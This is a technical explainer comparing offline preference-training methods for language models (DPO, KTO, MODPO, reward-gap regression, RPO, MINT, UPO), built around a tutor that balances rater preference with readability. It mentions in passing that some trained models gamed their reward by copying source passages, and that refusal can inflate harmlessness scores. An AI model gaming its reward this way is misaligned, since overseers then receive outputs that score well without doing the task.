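The σ factor weights each pair by the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the opposite of its label. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. At the optimum in the example, a label "A over B" has weight σ(−1) = 0.27 and a label "B over A" has weight 0.73. Since 73% of the labels are "A over B" and 27% are "B over A", their average gradients cancel and training stops there. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight can make the model's text degenerate.

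The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film-review continuations, so the true reward was known. Over 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO gave the most reward at any given distance from the reference model, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

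### Single ratings instead of pairs

With a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, nothing cancels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replace the missing partner with a baseline. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The value of a rated response is

v = λ_D · σ( r̂(y) − β·z₀ ) if the rating is good,

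v = λ_U · σ( β·z₀ − r̂(y) ) if the rating is bad,

and the loss is the average of λ − v, with the λ that belongs to the rating. The reference point z₀ is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), which makes β·z₀ the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. At the optimum for preferences alone, this average is 0.19 in the running example. A thumbs-up for A then has the value σ(0.45 − 0.19) = 0.56 and a thumbs-down for C has σ(0.19 + 1.55) = 0.85, taking both λs as 1.

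Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh samples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from the existing data. Within each small batch, they pair every prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. They don't use each prompt's own response because people often chose it for being unusually good or bad. The estimate is biased, and the whole batch shares one value, but leaving z₀ out lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5%.

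KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's implicit reward, while DPO gives them nearly full weight. If a response rated good has an implicit reward 4 below the baseline, the slope of σ is only 0.018, compared with 0.25 at the baseline, so the example has little effect on KTO's update. DPO gives a weight of 0.98 to a pair whose preferred response has an implicit reward 4 below that of the rejected one. KTO's low weighting protects against mislabelled data, although Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also discard difficult examples that the model needs.

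The KTO paper split UltraFeedback's preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, against 40.0% for DPO. With only one response per prompt, which halved the data and removed every pair, KTO scored 50.0%. In a similar test on OpenAssistant data, KTO on single responses had a win rate of 63% and DPO had 60%, but the margins of error were near four points, so the difference could be chance. For datasets with unequal numbers of good and bad ratings, the paper recommends choosing λ_D and λ_U so that the good examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

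With noisy labels, KTO and DPO optimise towards different policies. Suppose 73% of raters approve of A and 27% disapprove. The slope of σ is symmetric about zero, so KTO's net push on A is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 times that slope. This push is always upwards, with no balance point at 0.78. Badrinath and colleagues offer a proof that KTO reaches DPO's optimum when good and bad examples are balanced, but the proof applies the inverse of σ to each value before averaging, which changes the quantity being maximised.

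Ethayarajh and colleagues count KTO's behaviour here as an advantage. They prove that DPO's optimal policy can favour the response that most raters reject. For instance, if 60% of raters prefer A, β is 1 and the reference model gives B twice as often as A, DPO's optimal policy still gives B more often, by 4 to 3. DPO has raised A's odds by 50%, but B keeps its lead because the KL penalty holds the policy close to the reference model. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference model.

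### Subtracting the known reward

Now suppose that the policy should maximise r_p + αR, preference plus readability. The identity holds for any reward, so it holds for this sum:

r_p(x, y) + αR(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The raters' labels depend on r_p alone. To compare the policy with the labels we have to isolate r_p, which means moving the known part to the other side:

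r_p(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x) − αR(x, y).

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model cancels Z as before and gives the loss

L = −(average over pairs) log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − α·(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) ).

The known reward enters with a minus sign, even though it is to be maximised, because the implicit reward measures everything the policy is optimised for, while the labels measure only part of it. Subtracting the known reward leaves the part that the labels measure. The table shows this subtraction for the optimum at α = 2.

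| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the optimum | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Implicit reward | −0.29 | 0.71 | −2.29 |
| Implicit reward minus αR | −0.29 | −1.29 | −2.29 |

Neighbouring values in the last row differ by 1, as they do in r_p. The policy ranks B above A, but after the subtraction it correctly predicts that adults will choose A over B in 73% of comparisons.

For a single pair, the subtracted term is a margin that favours readable text. If the chosen answer is the more readable one, its implicit reward must exceed the other's by an extra α to reach the same loss. If it is the less readable one, the required gap shrinks by α, so the policy can rank the rejected answer higher with little increase in loss. Adding the term instead of subtracting it would train the policy towards r_p − αR, and at α = 2 the tutor would give the plain answer B about 3% of the time.

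Badrinath and colleagues correctly write the preference probability as a fraction in their appendix, but they swap the two responses when they rewrite it with σ. This reverses the sign of σ's whole argument, and the error carries over into the loss. If response 1 is the chosen one, the printed loss uses the probability that the rejected response wins, so training on it would teach the model to prefer rejected responses.

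Badrinath and colleagues subtract the advantage R − V instead of R, which makes no difference for a preference pair because V is the same for both responses and cancels. They suggest that a similar derivation should work for KTO. V would matter in KTO because each response is rated on its own, so V does not cancel, and z₀ is shared by the whole batch, so it cannot adjust for each prompt's difficulty.

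### MODPO: one preference dataset and several other rewards

Zhou and colleagues built Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) on this loss. Their objective is a weighted sum of rewards whose weights w₁, …, w_n add up to one. One of the rewards, number k, is known only through preference pairs, and a model or formula supplies the others. The loss is

L_MODPO = −(average over pairs of dataset k) log σ( (1/w_k) · [ r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − Σ_{i≠k} w_i · (r_i(y_w) − r_i(y_l)) ] ).

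With one preference reward of weight w and one auxiliary reward of weight 1 − w, this loss is the one above with α = (1 − w)/w and β replaced by β/w. The margin grows quickly as w decreases, because α is 1 at w = 0.5 and 9 at w = 0.1. At w = 0, α is undefined.

Training has two steps. The first is to fit a reward model to each of the other datasets, or take an existing one. The second is to train one policy for each choice of weights, always on the pairs in dataset k. All the policies use the same reward models, so training each policy takes about as much compute as a DPO run. Zhou and colleagues implemented this by adding two lines of code to DPO. They also prove that the subtracted term can be any function of the prompt and response, so it can be a readability formula or a learned reward.

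Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, on safety, used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts in which people compared the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They first trained a harmless model with DPO and used its implicit reward as the margin. They then trained on the helpfulness pairs, with weights w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For w = 0, they used the harmless model itself.

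In a controlled test, two public reward models replaced the human labels and also graded the results. MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those of on-policy reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum, at both penalty strengths (β = 0.1 and β = 0.5). MODPO did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can become harmless by refusing to answer. MODPO's lead was larger at β = 0.5, but its policies moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO also beat two simpler uses of DPO, one that averages the parameters of two separately trained models and one that mixes the two datasets with weighted losses.

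In the experiments with real human labels, GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness. MODPO again had the better trade-offs and took 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. It made little difference which of the two datasets supplied the margin, or whether the margin came from an implicit reward or a separate reward model.

The second experiment used QA-Feedback, in which a model answers questions from passages of Wikipedia. People compared the answers and marked three types of error: irrelevant text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. Existing reward models for these errors supplied the margins. The relevance and fact models give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with preference weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. MODPO had better trade-offs than reinforcement learning for all three error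 types, and it took 9.4 GPU hours per model, compared with 34.0 for reinforcement learning.

This second result is weaker evidence, because the reward models used in training also graded the answers. At low preference weights, some models learned to copy passages from the source, which avoids factual errors and omissions without producing a good answer. Neither experiment used human judges. The experiments do support the claims that the subtracted term moves a model in the intended direction and that changing the weights changes the balance.

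### Length penalties and offsets

Length is a common side effect of preference training. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO made answers dramatically longer when they skipped ordinary fine-tuning first, to the point where the models invented whole conversations. Length-regularised DPO counters this with the auxiliary reward R = −length. The two minus signs combine, so the term inside σ becomes

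r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) + α · (length of y_w − length of y_l).

Let α be 0.01 per token. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the pair gets a credit of 1 and its initial weight drops from 0.50 to 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy learns more from answers that won despite being shorter. At this α, 100 extra tokens exactly cancel a quality advantage that would win 73% of comparisons. That penalty may be far too strict for a tutor whose explanations need to be long.

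DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, has almost the same formula:

L = −(average over pairs) log σ( r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) − Δ ), with Δ ≥ 0.

The offset Δ represents how much better one response is than the other, which a preference label doesn't record. It grows with the difference between the two responses' scores for the quality the raters were judging. If one answer is dangerous and the other harmless, Δ is large, and the policy has to separate them more widely than two answers of similar quality. An auxiliary reward instead represents a goal that the labels leave out.

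Suppose someone sets the offset to the gap in r_p itself and applies the loss to noisy labels drawn in Bradley-Terry proportions, so that Δ is negative when the worse response wins. The labels already contain that gap, so this setup counts it twice and gives the same optimum as halving β, which is (0.92, 0.07, 0.01) in the running example. Such an offset sharpens the existing preference and cannot introduce a new goal such as readability. In ordinary use Δ is never negative, so it either raises a pair's initial weight or leaves it unchanged. An auxiliary reward can also lower the weight, and Badrinath and colleagues base their main objection to MODPO on this.

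### Whether the gradient can vanish or point the wrong way

The objection concerns pairs in which the auxiliary reward favours the rejected response. In MODPO's gradient the weight of a pair is

σ( r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w) + α·(R(y_w) − R(y_l)) ).

This weight is never negative, so every step on the pair raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even when R strongly favours the rejected one. The more strongly R favours the rejected response, the closer the weight gets to zero. Badrinath and colleagues conclude that training cannot optimise the objective in such cases.

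We can test this with the sky question at α = 2. Adults who compare A with B usually choose A, the less readable answer. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so a label "A over B" has weight σ(−2) = 0.12 and a label "B over A" has weight σ(2) = 0.88. The objection is right about individual labels, because an "A over B" label pushes the model towards A, though weakly, while the best policy would give B more often.

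The loss averages over labels, however. In Bradley-Terry proportions the push towards A is 0.73 · 0.12 − 0.27 · 0.88 = −0.15, so training moves towards B, as it should. A general formula explains this. If a share p of the labels favour A, and u is the current value of r̂(A) − r̂(B) − α·(R(A) − R(B)), the net push towards A is

p · σ(−u) − (1 − p) · σ(u) = p − σ(u).

Here σ(u) is the share of labels for A that the policy currently predicts. Training shifts the policy towards B whenever this share is too high. At the start the policy predicts 88%. It still gives A as often as the reference model does, despite a readability reward for B, and that would make sense only if adults strongly preferred A. The shift towards B stops when the prediction falls to 73%.

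| Labels for the pair | Initial push towards A | Final odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 73% for A | −0.15 | 0.61 to 1, the correct target |
| 50% for A (random) | −0.38 | 0.23 to 1, from readability alone |
| 100% for A | +0.12 | A without limit |

Raising α does not shrink the average push to zero in the first two rows. With 73% for A, the push approaches −0.27, because the labels for B approach full weight while the weight on the labels for A approaches zero. In that limit, all of the movement towards the readable answer comes from the minority of raters who chose it.

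The objection holds in the last row, which describes a normal dataset, because most files contain one label per pair. Even with three raters, 39% of such comparisons would be unanimous for A by chance. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a unanimous result only with an infinite gap in r_p, which no finite α can outweigh. Plain DPO has the same problem, since a single label gives it no finite stopping point either. The auxiliary reward reduces the initial push toward A from 0.50 to 0.12 but cannot reverse it. At α = 10 the push is about 0.00005, so this pair alone would barely change the tutor, although the best policy would answer B almost every time.

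Badrinath and colleagues also argue that ranking all possible responses exactly from comparisons alone requires many more labels than there are responses, while a reward function needs only one score per response. This argument is sound for plain DPO but weaker against MODPO, which takes the auxiliary reward as a number and uses comparisons only for the part of the reward that nobody can compute.

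### How far other pairs can replace the missing labels

A language model does not learn each pair separately. Suppose the tutor's file has 1,000 questions like the one about the sky, each with a complete answer, a plain answer and one label. About 731 labels favour the complete answer and 269 the plain one. If the network treats these questions alike, the pushes on its general tendency to write plainly add up to 731 · 0.12 − 269 · 0.88, or −0.15 per pair. Many labels on one pair give the same push, so one label on each of many similar questions can have the same effect as repeated labels.

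If the network instead memorises the questions, each pair moves separately towards its label. Which happens depends on the model's size, the variety of prompts and the length of training. The 269 pairs with large weights dominate at first, so generalisation probably helps most in a short run, such as a single pass through the data. More passes give the network more opportunity to fit individual labels.

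Zhou and colleagues in effect tested this strictly when they replaced the human labels in QA-Feedback with random ones and subtracted a weighted sum of the three error-based rewards. Random labels contain no information about quality, so only the margin could steer the model. If each pair had one fixed random label, as the description suggests, about half of the pairs pushed the model towards the response with the lower reward. MODPO still produced better trade-offs among the three rewards than reinforcement learning did. The safety experiment also supports this, since the weights had their intended effect even though helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on provocative prompts.

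Badrinath and colleagues report the opposite result. In their comparison, MODPO scored 0.32 for readability, barely above DPO's 0.31. As one possible cause, they point out that the chosen response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of their pairs and less safe in 22.2%. But vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the readability result. The readability score runs from 0 to 1, and its weight within R was only 0.05. With α at most 1, as in their settings for UPO, the margin from readability is at most 0.05, which can lower a pair's initial weight only from 0.50 to 0.49.

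A small margin is a more likely cause than a vanishing gradient. If we ignore ties and treat all gaps in readability as equal, a 54.1% share for the less readable response corresponds to a preference gap of log(0.541/0.459), or about 0.16. A margin of 0.05 does not outweigh that, so the loss still pushes towards harder text, which is correct for those weights. MODPO may have run with a larger α than UPO, which would change this estimate. A run with a much higher readability weight would be needed to separate the two explanations.

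Generalisation cannot help when the conflict is one-sided. If adults choose the complete answer for every question, no label in the file favours a plain answer over a complete one. Comparisons with a third response then give some temporary help. Suppose the running example has one noise-free label for each pair, with A over B, B over C and A over C. Their initial weights at α = 2 are 0.12, 0.88 and 0.50. The pushes sum to +0.62 for A and +0.76 for B, so the tutor at first moves towards the plain answer, because B's win over C has the largest weight. With enough training A overtakes B, since only an infinite gap satisfies the label "A over B". Rare harms are a harder case, because a file may contain only a few relevant pairs. In the data of Badrinath and colleagues, fewer than 5% of responses were unsafe.

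The designer can also build the missing disagreement into the loss by treating each label as correct with a probability of, say, 90%. A single label "A over B" then stops pushing towards A at u = log 9, or about 2.2. With α = 2 the tutor would still favour A slightly more than the reference model does, and with α = 3 it would shift towards B. α therefore has an effect again for pairs with one label. But the loss now infers how strongly each adult preferred the chosen answer from the assumed 90%, because a single label contains no evidence about that.

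## Putting the extra reward into the training data

A reward model learns from comparisons across the whole file, so it can estimate how strongly adults prefer one answer to another. After it assigns each stored response an estimated preference reward r_p, the tutor's makers can add αR to get one total score per response. The extra reward is then part of the data, so the loss needs no separate term for readability.

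### Relabelling by the combined score

The simplest version compares the total scores of the two responses in each pair and swaps the label if the response it ranks lower has the higher total. For the sky question, the totals are 1 for A, α for B and −1 for C, so the label "A over B" becomes "B over A" once α exceeds 1. The labels that rank A and B above C never change.

Relabelling can also work when every adult chose A over B, a case where the margin form, which subtracts αR inside the preference loss, fails. A reward model that generalises from other questions gives A a finite lead, and a large enough α outweighs it. A reward model that memorises the labels would have the same problem as the margin form, but its developers can check for this on held-out comparisons before they train the tutor.

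However, a hard label discards the size of the gap. Response B leads by 0.1 at α = 1.1 and by 9 at α = 10, yet the label is the same. The best policy barely changes as α passes 1, going from (0.63, 0.34, 0.03) at α = 0.9 to (0.58, 0.39, 0.03) at α = 1.1, but DPO trained to completion on the relabelled pairs would jump from always answering A to always answering B. Over a whole file the change is more gradual, because the gaps in r_p differ between questions and a higher α flips more labels.

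One fix is to sample the labels at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities. At α = 1.1, B would be labeled as preferred 52% of the time, and DPO would again have the right optimum. But if the reward gap is already known, training can use it directly.

### Regression on reward gaps

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) train the policy so that its implicit rewards differ by the same amount as the scores. Write g for the gap in score between two responses to one prompt. The loss is

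L = (average over pairs) ( g − [ r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) ] )².

As in DPO, the value V cancels, so the method needs no value network. For the tutor, g is the gap in r_p plus α times the gap in R. At α = 2, the target for B against A is 1, which equals the difference between their implicit rewards at the optimum (0.71 for B and −0.29 for A). Training stops widening the difference once it reaches this target, whereas training with a hard label would keep widening it.

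Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising this loss gives the best policy for the KL-penalised objective if the pairs cover all possible responses and the reference model gives each response a nonzero probability. The proof doesn't assume that the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model. The pairs don't need human labels, and the reward model can be larger than the policy because it isn't needed after training.

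NVIDIA arrived at a similar loss for a practical reason. A reward model had ranked most of the preference data for its 340-billion-parameter chatbot, so the scores already existed. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and others were far behind. DPO treated both kinds alike and unlearned good answers. The replacement, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), compares two probabilities instead of two gaps. With a for the implicit reward gap r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l), and g now multiplied by a scale factor η, the loss for one pair is

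σ(g) · log( σ(g)/σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(g)) · log( (1 − σ(g))/(1 − σ(a)) ).

This is the KL divergence between the win probability implied by the scores and the one implied by the policy. The push on the pair is σ(g) − σ(a), which equals the average push from labels drawn at random with win probability σ(g). *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that DPO is the special case in which g is infinite for every pair. Setting g to log 9 for every pair assumes that each label has a 90% probability of being correct.

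The squared loss and the KL loss are both lowest when every gap matches, but they weight pairs differently during training. At the start, a pair with a gap of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as a pair with a gap of 1 under the squared loss, but only about twice as large under the KL loss. A few extreme scores can therefore dominate the squared loss, which matters if the scores contain errors.

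In the Nemotron results, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 61.7% after DPO to 79.9% after three rounds of RPO, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.5% to 92.3%. Some or all of the gain could come from more data and longer training, because RPO started from the DPO model and used 300,000 examples, while DPO had used 160,000.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in a controlled experiment that treated a reward model's scores as ground truth. They sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring response with a random one. They then trained a model with each method on this dataset and used the same reward model to compare its answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates on held-out prompts.

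| Offline loss | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL form | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared form | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 68.9% |

The margins of error for the smaller model are between one and three points, and the larger model had only one run per method. Knowing the gaps gave no advantage over DPO here, and the squared form did clearly worse. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made little difference. However, a win rate doesn't penalise a policy for moving further from the reference model than the reward justifies, and the experiment used only one reward. The size of the gap should matter more when training has to trade off two goals, which this experiment did not test.

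Gap regression did better when the labels were skewed. Fisch and colleagues took pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled them with a reward model that served as the truth, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each set, they trained a new reward model on the labels and regressed the policy on the new model's reward gaps. This beat both DPO and IPO, an older method that sets the same finite gap for every pair, when the longer summary won half the time or less and when it won more than 60% of the time.

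A variant with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, did best when short summaries were favoured. It fits whichever reward model best matches the policy so far and adds a penalty for leaving the reference model. The five models were built around length, the bias being tested, so a designer would need to know the bias in advance to copy this method. On chatbot data without an added bias, plain gap regression and DPO tied, each winning 48.2% of direct comparisons.

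This suggests using the KL form for the tutor, with some care over the reward model. None of these experiments added a separate auxiliary reward, so only the algebra supports adding one. The arithmetic also requires r_p and R to be on compatible scales, and a judge's marks out of ten are not on the same scale as Bradley-Terry rewards.

### Asking for a score in the prompt

Another approach keeps the scores separate from the labels and tells the model which score to aim for. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns each scored pair into two. If the chosen response scored 9 and the rejected one 8, the first new pair adds an instruction such as "generate responses of score 9" to the prompt and keeps the original label. The second asks for a score of 8 and reverses the label. The reward for a response with score r under a target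 t is −(t − r)², so the response that matches the target is always preferred. Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the doubled dataset, and at inference the prompt always asks for the highest possible score.

The target also separates good winners from bad ones. Suppose one response scores 9 and another scores 1, and each appears only in a comparison with a response that scores 0. Both win, so nothing in plain DPO's training signal favours the better one. With targets in the prompt, the model learns to give the first when the target is 9 and the second when it is 1. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved on DPO for several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on three tests of following instructions, and that the larger number of pairs does not explain the gain. They also prove that the policy approaches the best one as the dataset grows, provided that the data has adequate coverage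 and the loss includes an extra imitation term.

The tutor's makers could put the combined score in the prompt. At α = 2, a request for a score of 2 would favour B, and a request for 1 would favour A. They could also ask for each quality separately. SteerLM conditions ordinary fine-tuning on several attributes, such as humour and toxicity, and Rewards-in-Context (Yang et al., 2024) puts target values for several rewards into the prompt. The balance can then be set in each prompt, so one model can serve both ten-year-olds and their teachers.

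The method is weakest when the instruction requests scores that the data don't cover. No stored answer to the sky question has both A's preference reward and B's readability, so a model asked for both must rely entirely on what it learned from other questions. Even a request for 10 requires extrapolation if the best stored answers score 9. Reversed pairs add a risk when the auxiliary reward is safety, because they train the model to give the less safe answer on request, and someone who can edit the instruction could get that answer by requesting a low score.

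### Choosing pairs by the weakest objective

When a file has several responses per prompt, the designer also has to choose which two to compare. Ranking responses by the sum of their scores can favor one that scores high on one measure and low on another. Suppose a precise but difficult answer scores 0.95 for quality and 0.15 for readability, and another answer scores 0.5 for both. The difficult answer ranks higher, 1.10 to 1.00, even though a child could not use it.

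In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead propose ranking responses by the lower of their two scores, one of several possible rules for combining objectives. The response with the highest minimum becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest minimum becomes the rejected one; the sum of the two scores breaks ties. *MINT* drops the pair if the two minimums differ by less than 0.25, and it leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

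The experiments covered emotional support and haggling over Craigslist goods, with 300 conversations for each. For every turn, the starting model wrote eight replies, some under instructions to focus on the task and others on rapport, so that the replies would vary in both. A frozen Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored each reply from 0 to 1 for progress on the task and for emotional quality. The replies were generated and scored only once, so training was offline.

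| Held-out turns | Mean lower score, before | After | Mean gap between scores, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (406 turns) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Haggling (103 turns) | 0.583 | 0.657 | 0.177 | 0.135 |

In emotional support both scores rose, from 0.53 to 0.72 for progress and from 0.47 to 0.71 for emotional quality. Part of the gain remained when the model conducted whole conversations with a simulated partner, falling from 0.235 on the first turn to an average of 0.145 over ten turns. In haggling the gain fell from 0.077 to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the rule helps most where the starting model is unbalanced. These numbers fit that conclusion, although the emotional-support model scored slightly lower than the original model before any fine-tuning when averaged over whole conversations (0.292 against 0.315).

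The experiment doesn't directly test whether ranking by the minimum beats ranking by the sum, because the main results include no model trained on pairs ranked by the sum. Picking the best of eight varied replies would probably raise both scores under either rule. The judge that selected the training pairs also graded the tests, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Still, the improvement over the starting model is large enough to take seriously.

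### Dropping pairs on which the objectives disagree

A stricter filter keeps only pairs in which one response is at least as good as the other on every objective, so the model isn't trained to sacrifice one goal for another. But in the data of Badrinath and colleagues, this filter would discard more than half the pairs on readability alone.

In the sky question, A and B are the conflicting pair. Dropping that pair leaves only "A over C" and "B over C" in the file, so the tutor learns to avoid C but not how to choose between the complete answer and the plain one. Gap regression would be affected less, because B leads C by 3 and A leads C by 2 when α = 2, and subtracting gives the missing gap of 1 between B and A.

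*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested excluding conflicting pairs. It used three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets with two, four and five objectives. In each of six rounds, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs. The method then collected 300 labels from reward models, each for one pair and one objective. It selected the labels predicted to change the policy most, in directions that earlier labels for the same objective had not covered. A second version skipped conflicting pairs and collected the same number of labels from the remaining pairs.

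Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For two of the three models, the drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness and harmlessness compete. Without this exclusion, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the method's choices on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

Vu and colleagues explain this with an inequality. Suppose preference labels favour A over B with probability 0.73, and readability labels favour A with probability 0.12. Whatever probability the policy assigns, it must differ from at least one of these by at least half the distance between them, about 0.31. A conflicting pair therefore always provides a training signal for at least one objective, whereas a pair on which the objectives agree can stop providing one once the policy agrees too. The inequality guarantees a signal from an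 individual label, but the signals from two objectives can still cancel.

Their examples show that some conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are more useful for training than others. In one pair, the user asked for help with a phishing website. One response refused and offered advice on building a legitimate site, while the other simply refused. The first scored 16.87 points higher for helpfulness and 6.19 lower for harmlessness. It wins easily with equal weights, and it also wins on its weaker objective, so both the sum and MINT's rule would keep this pair, while an agreement filter would discard it. In another pair, two nearly identical refusals to give out a senator's home address differed by only 0.25 and 2.69 points in opposite directions, so the model would learn very little from them.

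The evidence on the other side comes from somewhat different remedies. Vu and colleagues describe *Reward Consistency* (2025) as selecting examples on which the objectives agree. They say that *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) attributes worse trade-offs to conflicts and constructs new responses that avoid those conflicts. A new answer that is both complete and plain would give the tutor a better example than either A or B, so this method could help even though merely dropping pairs does harm. But it requires generating text, which a strictly fixed file rules out.

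The new experiment doesn't settle the question for fixed files either. It used new pairs in every round, separate labels for each objective, and a training method designed to combine conflicting gradients. An ordinary preference file has one overall label per pair, which may show much less about the conflict. The same reward models also supplied the labels and scored the results. On HelpSteer, the full method beat random selection by only about 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 100, so small losses from excluding conflicts there are weak evidence.

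For the tutor, discarding every disagreement looks like a poor default, since those pairs contain most of the file's information about the trade-off. Filtering by the size of the combined gap is more promising. It would keep the phishing pair, where the total differs by 10.68 points, and could drop the two refusals, where it differs by 2.44. MINT's threshold of 0.25 is a similar filter on the weaker score, but neither experiment compares such a filter with an agreement filter on the same fixed file.

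## A separate reward-weighted loss beside the preference loss

The tutor's makers can also leave the labels and the preference loss unchanged and add a second loss for readability. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) combines KTO with an advantage-weighted likelihood loss for the auxiliary reward in this way.

Badrinath and colleagues renamed the method Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) in the 2025 journal version. Other methods share its old name, Hybrid Preference Optimization. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an unrelated method that combines stored preference pairs with newly generated and labelled ones. It also mentions a third method of that name, by Song and others, which is a form of DPO regularised with unlabelled, newly generated responses.

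### The case against binary labels

Badrinath and colleagues derive their claim about the number of labels by treating the exact ranking of all possible responses as a sorting problem. Since n responses can be ordered in n! ways and each comparison has two possible outcomes, sorting them takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows like n · log n. For the three responses to the sky question, log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6, so sorting them takes three comparisons. A reward function can express any ranking directly, for example by giving each response a reward of 1 divided by its rank.

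The count is correct but has little bearing on training. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Scoring them all would take one score per text, and sorting them would take about 1,560 comparisons per text. Both are impossible, so both kinds of training rely on the network to generalise from a tiny sample.

A ranking also leaves out the sizes of the gaps between responses, which the best policy under a KL penalty depends on. If a formula already gives each response a number, reducing those numbers to one bit per pair wastes information. This doesn't show that pairs can't teach readability, because the makers could use their formula to label as many stored pairs as they like.

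### Splitting the target policy

UPO starts from the same target as the margin methods, the best policy for r_p + αR. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the target splits into two factors:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_r*(y|x) · exp(r_p(x, y)/β), with π_r*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(αR(x, y)/β).

Here π_r* is the best policy for the auxiliary reward alone. In the running example with α = 2 and β = 1, it is (0.17, 0.76, 0.07), the target of the offline methods when readability was the only reward. Multiplying it by exp(r_p) = (2.72, 1, 0.37) and rescaling gives (0.37, 0.61, 0.02), the intended optimum for both rewards together.

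This suggests training in two stages, first towards π_r* and then on the preferences with π_r* as the reference model. Perfect training would produce exactly the target. In the second stage, DPO's implicit reward is β · log(π_θ/π_r*), which equals r̂ − αR plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This stage therefore minimises MODPO's margin loss and has the same weakness when every label favours the less readable answer.

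UPO instead keeps the ordinary preference loss and adds a penalty on the distance between the policy and π_r*.

### The loss and the training loop

The quantity that UPO minimises is

L(θ) = L_pref(θ) − γ · (average over the file) exp( (α/β) · (R(x, y) − V(x)) ) · log π_θ(y|x),

where L_pref is the loss of KTO, DPO or another preference method, and γ sets the strength of the second part. V(x) comes from a value head, a small three-layer network on top of the language model, which learns by expectile regression. Its errors do not change the language model, because the training code blocks their gradient. With one score per response, V affects only how much each prompt counts.

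For each batch, the trainer computes the log-probabilities of the stored responses under the policy and the reference model, which the preference loss needs anyway. It looks up or computes R for each response, subtracts the value head's prediction and takes the exponential to get the weights. It then adds the two losses and updates the model and the value head. UPO generates no text and needs no extra pass through the language model. For LLaMA-13B, Badrinath and colleagues measured 0.00015 seconds of added computation per example. An offline version of PPO with the same rewards added 0.28 seconds because it needs another pass.

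In the appendix code, the second loss stays at zero for the first 100 steps while the value head starts training, and the value head's own loss has a weight of 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the second loss has half the nominal weight of the preference loss. The code also divides each response's log-probability by its length, which the formula does not. The algorithm listing in the 2024 draft puts γ on the preference loss instead, which at 0.5 would give the second loss twice the nominal weight of the preference loss. The equations and the code both put γ on the second loss, so the listing is probably a mistake.

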